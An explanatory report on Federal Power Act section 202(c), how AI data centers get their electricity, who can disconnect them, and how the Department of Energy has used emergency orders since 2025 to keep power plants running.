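# Federal Power Act Emergency Orders and Government Control of Electricity to AI Data Centers

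## How does electricity reach an AI data center, and who controls it?

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Secretary of Energy give temporary orders over the electricity system during a war or an emergency. Congress enacted it in 1935, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has held the authority since 1977. DOE has used it since May 2025 to keep power plants open past their planned closing dates, and since January 2026 to let grid operators switch data centers and other large customers to their own backup generators. In September 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed the authority.

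The backup-generator orders linked an old emergency authority, section 202(c), to artificial intelligence. The largest data centers that train the most capable AI models (frontier models) need as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and they stop without it. Cutting off electricity is therefore an obvious possible way to halt a training run, whether under section 202(c) or some other federal, state or contractual authority. How promising this is depends on where a particular site gets its electricity, whose employees can disconnect it, and which public body can order them to do so.

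### From the power plant to the chips

Power plants feed the transmission system, a network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity over long distances. Transformers at the plant raise the voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, because lines lose less energy at higher voltages. Near customers, substations lower the voltage and pass the power to the distribution system, the overhead lines and buried cables that serve houses and shops.

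Engineers measure electric power in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, and in gigawatts (GW), each a thousand megawatts. A single site that draws tens of megawatts or more is a "large load". The largest usually bypass the distribution system and take power from a transmission line through their own substation. Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built and SpaceX now owns, is an extreme case. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), Musk announced on November 29 that the site was getting a 500,000-volt connection.

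On the data center's site, more transformers lower the voltage to what the equipment can use, and batteries sit between the supply and the racks of chips. The meter marks the commercial boundary. The public lines and power plants are in front of the meter, and the customer's own switchgear, batteries and generators are behind it (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*).

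Circuit breakers, switches built to interrupt heavy currents, are installed at every stage from the power plant to the data center. A plant's operators can disconnect their generator from the grid. The owner of a transmission line can open the breakers at its ends from a control room, and if the line serves only one data center, other customers keep their power. A distribution utility can do the same to a feeder, the local line that supplies a few streets or an industrial park. The data center's staff can open its main breaker. They or their contractors also run any generators behind the meter, so an outsider can shut those generators off only by giving the staff an order they will obey or by cutting off the fuel.

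Grid operators mostly work by instructing other companies. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, does not own the power lines, so its dispatchers tell the companies that own them what is needed. The Department of Energy (DOE) worked through the same chain in *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which covered three hot days in May. Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed PJM and authorized it to call on its transmission owners and distribution companies. In most of the country, no federal official directly controls the breakers. The exceptions are federally owned systems such as the Bonneville Power Administration, a part of DOE that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies Memphis.

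### Who governs what

States regulated electricity before the federal government did. The Michigan Law Review essay *The President and the Power Grid* recounts that the electricity business was still local in 1917, when the technology for long-distance, high-voltage lines had not yet emerged and about three-quarters of American homes had no electric power. As electric companies consolidated into large private monopolies, state utility commissions regulated their prices. The commissions still set the retail prices that utilities charge. Congress added federal regulation in 1935, largely to cover the interstate sales that states could not regulate.

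The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer will resell the power. States regulate retail sales, which are sales to the final user, and Congress left them substantial authority over the power plants in their territory. A data center that buys from a utility is a final user, however large it is, so its rates and the terms on which the utility may disconnect it are in the first instance a state matter.

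AI companies have built heavily in two places that do not fit this scheme, Texas and the area TVA serves. The grid that serves most of Texas lies almost entirely within the state, so the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees its wholesale market instead of FERC, and an operator named ERCOT runs it. Of the 99 large AI data centers tracked by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images and permits, 15 are in Texas, more than in any other state. TVA's board sets its rates without oversight from a state commission.

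Reliability is regulated separately. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit overseen by FERC, writes standards that bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, including those in Texas. NERC also certifies the organizations that fill two key roles. A balancing authority continuously matches generation to demand in its area. A reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and has the highest authority over its safe operation, and it can act before an emergency develops. NERC's rules place every load and generator under exactly one balancing authority, and every balancing authority under exactly one reliability coordinator. PJM holds both roles for its region. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest, is the same type of organization.

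DOE's role is to respond to emergencies. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity that in the Secretary's judgment will best meet the emergency. Until 2025 this power was marginal, and FERC and the states did nearly all of the regulating. *The President and the Power Grid* treats the recent orders as a shift of authority to the president from the expert agencies that Congress created. DOE defends the orders by saying that the shortage is real. Its May 2026 order cites a NERC assessment that PJM is at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, with data centers as the main source of new demand.

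### What happens when supply runs short

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand continuously. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Operators will cut off some customers to prevent that, a step called load shedding. It is the last in a sequence of steps that NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011-4, organizes into three Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) levels. The steps in the table draw on MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022); other operators' lists differ in detail.

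| Level | Condition | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is running or committed, and the operator doubts that it can keep its required reserves | Holds its reserves back for now |
| EEA 2 | The area can no longer meet its expected needs by normal means | Calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use, draws on contingency reserves, buys emergency power, appeals to the public to use less, prepares to shed load |
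| EEA 3 | Interruption of firm load is imminent or under way | Sheds firm load, for example through rolling outages |

Firm load is demand the supplier has agreed to serve without planned interruption, which covers nearly every household. Only a reliability coordinator can declare an alert, on its own initiative or when a balancing authority asks. It can skip levels, since a sudden failure can put a region directly into level 3. When a shortage builds slowly, though, the balancing authority must first have brought every available generator online and used the demand reductions its customer agreements allow.

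Ahead of the peak on May 18, 2026, PJM had already recalled generators and lines from maintenance where it could and issued a level 1 alert, but it still expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. The Department of Energy responded with an order that let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during level 3. PJM proposed to use this new step after almost all its other tools and before interrupting any firm load.

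During load shedding, the balancing authority determines how many megawatts to cut, and the transmission and distribution companies open breakers until they reach that figure. Relays also shed some load automatically when frequency or voltage drops too far. Manual shedding usually rotates outages among distribution feeders. A data center on its own transmission line is not on any of those feeders, so the ordinary rotation can miss it unless the utility has made separate arrangements. Operators protect hospitals and other critical services, but the process does not otherwise depend on what customers use electricity for.

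### How large the clusters are

A frontier training cluster is the set of linked chips, in one or more data centers, that trains one of the most capable models. Nobody publishes a reliable list of which chips are training which models, so the best available measure is the size of the sites. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW of "IT power", the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. Next were Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses (1,037 MW), OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (824 MW), and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW). The 99 sites in the ranking had a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

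These are estimates, and they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, still ranked Colossus 2 second at about 946 MW. Epoch estimates that its figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the true order at the top of the list could differ. The figures also measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. A company may also split one site among several jobs. Even so, the largest sites are clearly growing. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW and New Carlisle 1,925 MW by 2028.

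### Four ways to supply a cluster

New Carlisle is the conventional case. It takes grid service from the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, in PJM's region. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists diesel generators for backup. The utility's staff can open the breakers, PJM can instruct the utility in an emergency, and Indiana's utility commission regulates the service.

A second arrangement puts the data center beside an existing power plant, which supplies it directly. Holbrook and colleagues report that Texas regulators approved one in May 2026 between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County, though the data center is not known to be a frontier training cluster. If the plant is on the grid, the data center remains electrically joined to it, even when the connection permits only exports. Direct supply also diverts power that other customers had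 been using, so regulators have attached conditions. The two Texas arrangements approved by May 2026 require the data center to cut its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant to return its full output to the grid, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT.

The third arrangement, on-site generation together with a grid connection, has become common at the largest sites, mainly because it is faster. Utilities can take years to connect a new large load, while gas turbines on trailers can arrive in weeks. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the data firm Cleanview, reports that the developer Crusoe finished ten gas turbines with a combined 360 MW at Abilene in January 2026. The turbines let OpenAI start large training runs while the grid connection was still growing. They would cover roughly a third of the site's full load, based on Epoch's later estimate of 824 MW of IT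 power, plus overhead, though Crusoe has been adding more.

Colossus 2 also has both its own gas plant and a grid connection, but the gas plant came first. The plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW in March 2026. In November, Musk put the new TVA connection at almost 1 GW, and on December 1 The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was using it. The figure is Musk's. Voltgrid News noted that TVA had not given one, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. At full load, the site would need at least 1,500 MW, including overhead. If Musk is right, neither source could supply all of that alone, but either could keep a large part of the site running.

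A data center's grid connection is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if it lost the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe several hypothetical 1,000 MW data centers. One has 250 MW of its own generation and imports the rest, so without the grid it could run at a quarter of its size. Another has 1,200 MW of its own generation and a connection that can import only 250 MW. Losing the grid would barely affect it, provided its plant can run in isolation, but losing the plant would force it to shed at least 750 MW. Regulators could describe both as grid-connected data centers with on-site gas.

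An islanded site makes all its own power and has no connection to the public grid. (Engineers also use the word for a grid-connected site that has temporarily disconnected.) The largest one close to operation for a frontier developer is Stargate Frontier, which Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Holbrook and colleagues describe it as off-grid, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that its power supplier received a permit on November 19, 2026 for 620 gas engines with a combined 2,582 MW. Construction was well advanced at that point, but there was no confirmation that the site was running. Meta has two off-grid gas plants of 200 MW each in New Albany, Ohio, which Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* described as nearly complete. Other buildings on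 the campus use the grid, and Cleanview expects Meta to connect the off-grid plants too once its ten-year supply agreement ends.

Most of the authority described earlier does not apply to an islanded site, because no utility serves it and no grid operator balances it. The remaining controls are permits and fuel. State regulators issue the air permit, and gas usually arrives by pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant for another Stargate site, Project Jupiter, and Thomas thinks the project will probably miss its 2027 target as a result. Permits seem to give a state much less control once it has granted them. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned on a pause in data center permits, but said in November that she would have no power to stop projects that already have permits.

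It is unclear how many frontier clusters will end up islanded. In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation. Only about 2 GW of that was operating, three-quarters of it at the two Colossus sites. Two gigawatts is roughly a tenth of the facility power that Epoch tracks, though the two datasets do not match exactly. Thomas projects between 5 and 13 GW at the end of 2027. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders and expect several years of very fast growth, but Axios' *Future of Energy* suggests that further trouble at off-grid projects could leave the AI boom more dependent on the grid than many companies hope. Thomas also finds that many developers see on-site power as a stopgap until the utility can connect them, and Colossus 2 is now an example. The three largest clusters all currently have grid connections, and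 two of them also have substantial generation of their own.

### Backup generators and batteries

Unlike on-site generation, a backup generator, usually a diesel engine, stands idle until the normal supply fails. Its air permit normally limits how many hours it may run, which is one reason grid operators have wanted a federal order before calling on it. Department of Energy officials estimate that tens of gigawatts of backup generation are readily available nationwide. At a site with its own gas plant and a growing grid connection, the turbines can supply the site at first, then become the backup once the utility's supply proves dependable.

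Batteries traditionally supply power for the seconds or minutes between a power failure and the generators getting up to speed. At AI data centers, they also smooth out swings in demand. Thousands of chips working on one training run tend to start and pause together, so the site's demand can jump or drop faster than a gas turbine can follow. Batteries respond in milliseconds, which matters most where there is no large grid to absorb the swings. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack units in a satellite image from July 2026.

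## What does section 202(c) allow, and how was it used before 2025?

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935 in response to electricity shortages during the First World War. Arms production had used up the supply in industrial districts such as Niagara Falls and Pittsburgh, while power stations elsewhere had spare capacity but no lines to send the power over. In 1919 the Secretary of War asked Colonel Charles Keller to study the problem, and Keller mainly recommended joining the separate systems together. *The President and the Power Grid* traces the provision back to his report. A Senate committee described it at the time as a temporary power to prevent another wartime shortage, and noted that droughts could cause similar trouble. This history helps explain why the wording is mostly about getting electricity to places that lack it.

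### The wording

The core of the provision is one long sentence that Congress has not changed since 1935. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* still refers to "the Commission", meaning the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, but the Secretary of Energy now holds the authority.

The Secretary may act "during the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged". Congress did not specify whether the war must be declared, and on its face the text does not require the Secretary to find a shortage first. But any order must still "best meet the emergency", so a wartime order probably needs some emergency to address. The war trigger has mattered less than might be expected. The Federal Power Commission issued the first orders in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, so it relied on the emergency trigger, finding that defense production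 had caused a sudden increase in demand in the Southeast. Two-thirds of the wartime entries in the appendix to *The President and the Power Grid* are from before December 1941.

To use the emergency trigger, the Secretary has to determine that an emergency exists because of one of these causes:

- a sudden increase in the demand for electricity
- a shortage of electricity
- a shortage of facilities for generating or transmitting it
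- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

The word "sudden" applies only to demand, so a shortage that builds up slowly can still be on the list, though it must also amount to an emergency. The main uncertainty is what the last item, "other causes", covers. Taken alone, it could include a cyberattack, an earthquake or a dangerous AI system. However, judges often read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the items before it, and here those items all concern the supply of electricity. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted "emergency" itself narrowly, tying it to a risk to grid reliability that needs an immediate response from DOE.

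During a war or an emergency, the Secretary may require "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". A connection joins two systems that were separate or too weakly joined. Generation means running a power plant, and interchange means trading power between systems. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as discretion to require almost any change to the operation of the electricity system. That description may be too broad, because each item on the list involves producing or moving electricity, and none mentions disconnecting a customer or reducing what it draws. No order before 2025 raised the question of whether authority over "delivery" includes authority to stop a delivery. The report also notes that DOE has apparently never used the section even to make a generator reduce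 its output.

The remedy must be one that, in the Secretary's judgment, will "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The phrase "in its judgment" gives the Secretary considerable room to choose among remedies, but it does less to relax the earlier requirement that an emergency exist. The standard also ties each order to the emergency that justified it. A Secretary who found a shortage of generation in Ohio would have trouble explaining how an order that did nothing about that shortage could "best meet" it.

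Section 202(c) refers to "temporary connections", but Congress set no maximum length for them. The Federal Power Commission used that freedom to let an interconnection in the Pacific Northwest run for eight years from 1947, and its 1972 order connecting Cleveland's municipal system to the local private utility had no end date.

### How DOE issues an order

The Secretary can act on a complaint or on the Secretary's own initiative, "with or without notice, hearing, or report", and so can issue an order very quickly. The Department of Energy's *DOE 202(c) Orders Issued Prior to 2020* lists an order dated August 14, 2003, the day of the Northeast blackout.

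DOE filled in the procedure with regulations in 1981, which are still in force. The eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981) defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The cause may be a breakdown, the weather, a jump in demand, a lack of fuel, or a regulator's decision to forbid the use of a facility. A long shortage caused by bad planning can also qualify, but the utility must then make its own firm arrangements to avoid needing a continuing order. A dispute over price or contract terms generally does not count unless service is about to fail.

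This definition is narrower than the statute because it requires an inadequate supply of electricity and omits the phrase "other causes." DOE could amend its regulations, but the current ones do not support an order whose purpose is unrelated to supply.

The regulations also include numerical guidelines, under which DOE may consider a utility short of fuel or energy if, without help, it would fall short of its normal daily energy needs by 10 percent or more, or could not meet its normal peak demand. DOE weighs conditions such as coal stocks that are at 30 days or less and still falling, and gas deliveries that are 20 percent below requirements and not expected to improve for 30 days. A utility with higher stocks can still claim an emergency.

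A utility, a state utility commission, a state energy agency or a governor can apply for a 202(c) order. The application must include 30 days of data on peak demand and on customers whose contracts let the utility interrupt their service. The applicant must show that it cannot keep serving its firm customers without more power, describe what it has done to reduce demand, and show that it tried to obtain power voluntarily. The applicant must also name the companies it wants help from and propose how to pay them. Those companies have three calendar days to respond. DOE first proposed ten days but shortened the period because some emergencies require a faster response.

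The procedure is designed for one utility requesting another's electricity. It covers reductions in customers' use only as a step the applicant takes on its own system. In its explanation of the regulations, published in the Federal Register's *Rules and Regulations* (1981), DOE wrote that it did not generally expect a supplying utility to cut service to its own customers. If cuts became unavoidable, DOE expected the applicant to cut its own customers first, and at least as deeply as the supplier cut its own. Another part of section 202, from 1978, is relevant to how utilities share out such cuts. Under it, FERC must require utilities to handle shortages with due regard for public health and safety, and without "undue prejudice or disadvantage" to anyone they serve.

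### Who can receive an order

Section 202(c) does not list who can receive an order. The 1981 regulations apply to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing power. An entity can be a government agency, a municipality, a cooperative, or "a private or public corporation (utility)".

The word "(utility)" matters for any company that generates its own power. The American Hospital Association had worried that DOE could issue orders to hospitals that generate both electricity and heat. DOE replied that it had clarified the definition, and that hospitals and "industrial cogenerators", meaning factories that do the same thing, were exempt. The definition mentions neither, so the exemption must depend on "(utility)" limiting which corporations it covers. On that reading, an AI company that owns gas turbines solely to supply its own data center looks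 more like an exempt factory than a utility, although read literally, the definition would cover it as a private corporation with generating facilities.

Earlier orders suggest a broader reach. In June 1941 the Federal Power Commission ordered the Carolina Aluminum Company, a manufacturer, to run its hydroelectric plants continuously and deliver the power. It also ordered that a 100,000-volt circuit be built from a Duke Power substation to one of the aluminum company's. In 1942 it ordered the cities of Jacksonville and Gainesville, along with Florida Power & Light, to build lines and connect their systems. The Carolina Aluminum order is probably the best precedent for applying the section to an industrial company with its own power plants, although it predates DOE's assurance to the factories by forty years and required the company to produce more power.

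The authority also extends to Texas, where DOE has issued orders to ERCOT even though FERC does not oversee ERCOT's wholesale market. This difference between the two agencies is significant because Texas has so many large AI data centers.

### Who pays

Under the statute, the companies first try to agree on payment themselves. If they cannot, the agency can hold a hearing, before or after the order takes effect, and set "just and reasonable" terms, including compensation. Under the 1981 regulations, DOE sets the conditions of service and refers disputes over rates to FERC. DOE wrote at the time that it did not intend the supplying company's customers to be worse off.

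None of this money comes from the federal government. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, points out that DOE cannot itself let a plant's owner recover its costs from electricity customers, so the owner has to rely on existing market rules or file a proposal with federal or state regulators. This arrangement makes sense when a utility in trouble buys power from its neighbor, but is less suitable when no one asked for the electricity. The statute also has no procedure for compensating a customer that loses its supply.

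### The 2015 amendments

For eighty years, a company that obeyed a federal order to run its plant might break the pollution limits in its permit, and nothing in section 202(c) protected it from the consequences. Congress dealt with this in December 2015 by adding four paragraphs to the section.

The most important provision protects a company when complying with an order causes it to break a federal, state or local environmental rule. The law does not treat that as a violation, and neither regulators nor private citizens can sue over it. The protection covers voluntary compliance too, so a plant owner that DOE merely permits to exceed its limits is as safe as one that DOE compels. If a court later sets the order aside, whatever the company had to do to comply while the order was in effect stays protected. The protection applies only to environmental law, so a company that broke a supply contract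 while following an order would need some other defense.

In return, Congress put limits on orders that may conflict with environmental rules. DOE must restrict them to the hours needed to meet the emergency and, as far as practicable, keep them consistent with the rules and minimize environmental harm. They expire after at most 90 days. DOE can renew them for up to 90 days at a time, but must first consult the federal agency responsible for the rule. That agency can set conditions, and DOE can reject a condition only if it explains publicly that the condition would prevent the order from dealing with the emergency.

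Congress did not cap the number of renewals. The 90-day limit does not apply to an order that raises no environmental conflict, such as one that only connects two transmission lines.

Rolsma (2025), in *The New Reliability Override*, argues that the amendments transformed section 202(c). Federal regulators had once used it to push reluctant utilities into cooperating. Under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, grid operators facing blackouts used it to get permission to run plants beyond their pollution limits. The timing of DOE's orders fits this argument. DOE issued none between September 2008 and April 2017, and most of those from 2017 to 2024 gave this kind of permission. Severe weather and tighter pollution rules probably contributed to the change as well.

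### Penalties and appeals

Section 202(c) contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on the general provisions of the Federal Power Act. These allow civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, and criminal penalties for willful violations. Congress gave FERC the power to impose the civil penalties, but DOE issues the orders, and it is not obvious which agency would pursue a company that refused to comply. There was little reason to settle this between 2017 and 2024, because grid operators and utilities had requested the orders themselves.

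Anyone who wants to challenge an order must first ask DOE for a rehearing. Section 313 of the Act gives a party harmed by the order 30 days to do so. If DOE does not act on the request within another 30 days, the law treats it as denied. The party then has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, either the one for the utility's region or the D.C. Circuit. The court normally considers only objections that the party raised on rehearing, and it accepts DOE's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

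The order stays in force while it is being challenged, unless DOE or the court specifically suspends it. This gives the Secretary a large practical advantage, because a 90-day order can easily expire before any judge rules on it. In May 2025, DOE first ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule on the challenge until September 2026. A company that lost power under an order would presumably ask for an immediate suspension instead of waiting for a ruling.

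### The record from 1941 to 2024

Rolsma catalogued every use of section 202(c) since 1935. The Congressional Research Service reports that, by Rolsma's count, the government used it 29 times before 2000, and 22 of those uses were related to the Second World War.

The wartime orders mostly connected neighboring utilities or sent power to military production. In November 1941 the Commission ordered electric companies to deliver up to 10,000 kilowatts for the Pittsburgh Metallurgical Company, which is a precedent for using section 202(c) on behalf of one named industrial customer. The next month it ordered a connection between Virginia and Maryland, partly to supply a new War Department office building, evidently the Pentagon. But when the Commission wanted people in the Southeast to use less electricity in June 1941, it only recommended this. The appendix to *The President and the Power Grid*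 does not explain the choice, and it lists no order from 1941 to 2022 that required a customer to use less.

The Commission issued seven more orders between the war and 1977. It declined to use the section during the Arab oil embargo of the early 1970s, and a utility challenged that decision in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), reasoning that dependence on foreign oil was a continuing problem, whereas section 202(c) was for temporary emergencies of the kind that wars cause. Because the court was reviewing a decision not to act, it did not have to decide how far the agency's power extended.

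DOE was created in 1977 and received six applications by 1981, but it did not issue its first order until December 2000, during the California energy crisis. From then until the end of 2024, it used the authority for 16 separate events, ten of them storms or heat waves. The table gives examples from both periods, with lengths from the appendix and the Congressional Research Service.

| Start | What the order required or allowed | Length |
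|---|---|---|
| April 1966 | A connection between Georgia Power and Crisp County, Georgia, after several outages | 5 years 9 months |
| December 2000 | Suppliers to generate and deliver power when California's grid operator asked | 7 days, then extended |
| August 2003 | Use of an undersea cable between Connecticut and Long Island after the Northeast blackout | 18 days, then extended |
| December 2005 | Continued operation of the Potomac River power plant near Washington | 558 days with renewals |
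| September 2008 | Temporary connections to restore power in Texas after Hurricane Ike | 48 days |
| June 2017 | Two Virginia coal units to run when needed, despite mercury limits | 630 days with renewals |
| February 2021 | Texas plants to exceed pollution limits during Winter Storm Uri | 5 days |
| September 2021 | California plants to exceed pollution limits during extreme heat | 60 days |
| September 2023 | Texas plants to exceed pollution limits during a heat wave | 4 hours on each of two days |

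The Texas order of September 2023 lasted eight hours in total, the shortest that the Congressional Research Service found. ERCOT expected demand to peak in the same few hours on two days, and DOE limited the order to those hours. The order let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their limits on pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and mercury, but only if the grid needed them. This is a good example of what Congress seems to have wanted in 2015.

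The Virginia orders lasted from June 16, 2017 to March 8, 2019, the longest run among the orders on DOE's website. Two coal-fired units at Yorktown did not meet federal mercury standards, but the area needed them until Dominion Energy finished a new transmission line. PJM repeatedly asked DOE to let the units run in the meantime. The orders covered 630 days, or seven full 90-day periods, so DOE had shown before 2025 that it could extend an "emergency" well past a year by renewing its orders. However, these orders had a defined end, the completion of the line, and the units could run only when PJM needed them.

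The earlier case most like the retirement-delay orders that began in 2025 involved the Potomac River power plant. In August 2005 its owner, Mirant, decided to stop generating there. The District of Columbia's utility commission asked DOE to intervene because central Washington's supply would not meet reliability standards without the plant, and DOE ordered Mirant to keep it operating. *The President and the Power Grid* lists this order in its appendix, so it goes a little too far in describing orders that stop particular plants from retiring as having no historical precedent. The essay also finds that DOE issued no order before May 2025 without a formal request from a utility, a state or a grid operator.

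According to Kranz, DOE issued eight orders from 2020 to 2024, all in response to extreme weather and all at the request of a plant owner, grid operator or transmission company. Kranz says the orders lasted one to four days, but several lasted longer, including the 60-day California order. Even the longer orders were for specific events that someone on the grid had reported.

### Rationing under other laws

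When the federal government has forced industry to use less energy, it has relied on statutes other than section 202(c). The most drastic case came before section 202(c) existed. The Food and Fuel Control Act of 1917 gave President Wilson wartime control over food and fuel, and he created the Fuel Administration to manage the fuel. In the severe winter that followed, coal piled up behind congested railroads while homes and ships ran short.

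On January 17, 1918, the Fuel Administrator, Harry Garfield, ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days, and then on every Monday until late March. He exempted plants that would suffer serious damage if they stopped, makers of perishable food, and some war industries. The Monday closures ended early, in February.

Garfield's order forbade manufacturers to burn fuel or use power derived from it. It therefore applied directly to the user, whether a factory bought electricity from a utility or generated its own from coal, and it didn't require anyone to cut off the factory's power. A similar order would cover an off-grid data center that burns gas as well as one on the grid. But Wilson and Garfield had a wartime statute that covered fuel and its use, and those powers lapsed after the war.

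During the Second World War, the War Production Board, which directed industrial output, imposed compulsory limits on electricity use. Its authority came from the president's power to allocate scarce materials and facilities, which Congress broadened in Title III of the Second War Powers Act of 1942. From February 1, 1945 until that May, the Board banned the use of electricity for advertising signs, shop windows and decorative lighting, mainly to save coal. The ban fell on shops, theaters and advertisers, so it is a weaker precedent than Garfield's for closing an industrial site. Congress put a version of the allocation power into the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is still in force.

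## How have emergency orders kept power plants running since 2025?

Before May 2025, DOE issued section 202(c) orders only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked for one. Since then, it has issued orders on its own initiative to keep seven power plants available past the dates their owners planned to close or idle them. By December 5, 2026, DOE had issued 33 of these orders and had not let any plant's orders lapse.

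### The policy behind the orders

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14156, which declared a national energy emergency. He found that the country's inadequate energy production, transportation, refining and generation threatened its economy, national security and foreign policy. Congress left it to DOE to determine whether an electricity emergency exists under section 202(c), so a presidential declaration does not trigger that section by itself. DOE says the declaration helped inform its own findings.

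Trump addressed the grid specifically in Executive Order 14262, signed on April 8, 2025. He described an unprecedented surge in electricity demand and named AI data centers as one cause. He told DOE to speed up its handling of emergency orders when a grid operator foresees blackouts. He also told it to develop a single method for judging whether each region has enough generation, and to identify the plants that matter most. DOE was then to use every available legal mechanism, including section 202(c), to keep those plants on the grid.

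Trump directed DOE to stop critical plants from closing, and also from switching fuels if the switch would reduce their accredited capacity, the output a grid operator counts on when supplies are tight. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order is vague about how long these interventions should last, and that DOE could read it as calling for action over several years or indefinitely.

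### The Resource Adequacy Report

DOE published its method and results in July 2025 as the *Resource Adequacy Report*. The report compared supply and demand hour by hour for 2030, using past weather to vary both. It assumed demand would grow by 101 GW, 50 GW of it from data centers. It then estimated the "loss-of-load hours", the hours in a year when supply would fall short of demand.

| Case | Loss-of-load hours a year |
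|---|---|
| Current system | 8.1 |
| 2030, if plants retire as planned | 817 |
| 2030, if no plants retire | 269.9 |

These results partly support keeping plants open. Canceling every retirement would remove about two-thirds of the projected hours of shortage but still leave 33 times as many as today. New power plants would have to cover the rest, or some of the new demand would have to stay off the grid.

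DOE also described the 817 hours as "unrealizable AI and data center load growth" under its assumptions about what gets built and what closes, not as a forecast of blackouts. Its report said reliability coordinators would not let demand grow enough to endanger the system, so many of the projected data centers would have to wait. That is a good reason to build more generation but a weaker reason to declare an emergency in 2025, because delaying a data center does not cut off power to households.

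One objection is that the result depends heavily on how much new generation DOE assumed, and that developers respond to a shortage by building. In MISO's April 2026 capacity auction, for example, the capacity offered grew more than demand did. Besides its own report, DOE also relies on NERC assessments, which state regulators in the region have called unreliable and inconsistent.

The Department of Energy argues that new plants will not arrive in time. In its *Order No. 202-26-39*, from August 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright noted that 87 GW of projects in MISO's region had signed connection agreements but were not yet operating. Projects in MISO's new fast-track process are at least three years away, and buyers of gas turbines face waits of one to seven years. This is a reasonable argument against relying on new construction, but it also implies that the shortage will last for years,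 which fits poorly with a power that Congress described as temporary.

DOE issued its first two orders delaying plant retirements before it published the report, so the report cannot have been their original basis. DOE later used the report's projections to defend the orders.

### J.H. Campbell, from the first order to the seventh

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, owns most of J.H. Campbell, a 1,420 MW coal plant in West Olive. In 2021 it announced it would close the plant in 2025, fifteen years before the end of its design life. The company bought an existing 1,200 MW gas plant in Covert, Michigan, to help replace Campbell. Michigan's utility commission and MISO approved the retirement, and the retirement date was May 31, 2025, according to a Consumers Energy progress report. The company had projected that closing Campbell would save its customers $600 million over 20 years, according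 to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s Order to Keep Michigan Coal Plant Running Has Cost $80 Million*.

On May 23, 2025, eight days before Campbell was due to close, Wright issued Order No. 202-25-3, directing MISO and Consumers to "take all measures necessary" to keep the plant available until August 21. He also told MISO to use "economic dispatch", which means choosing the cheapest available mix of plants that keeps the grid secure. Consumers therefore had to keep Campbell staffed and fueled, but MISO decided how much it ran.

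MISO does not appear to have asked for the order. When it approved the retirement, it had not identified any reliability risk from losing Campbell in particular. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), the Department of Energy argued that none of this mattered because the statute lets the Secretary act on his own motion and does not require him to consult the states first.

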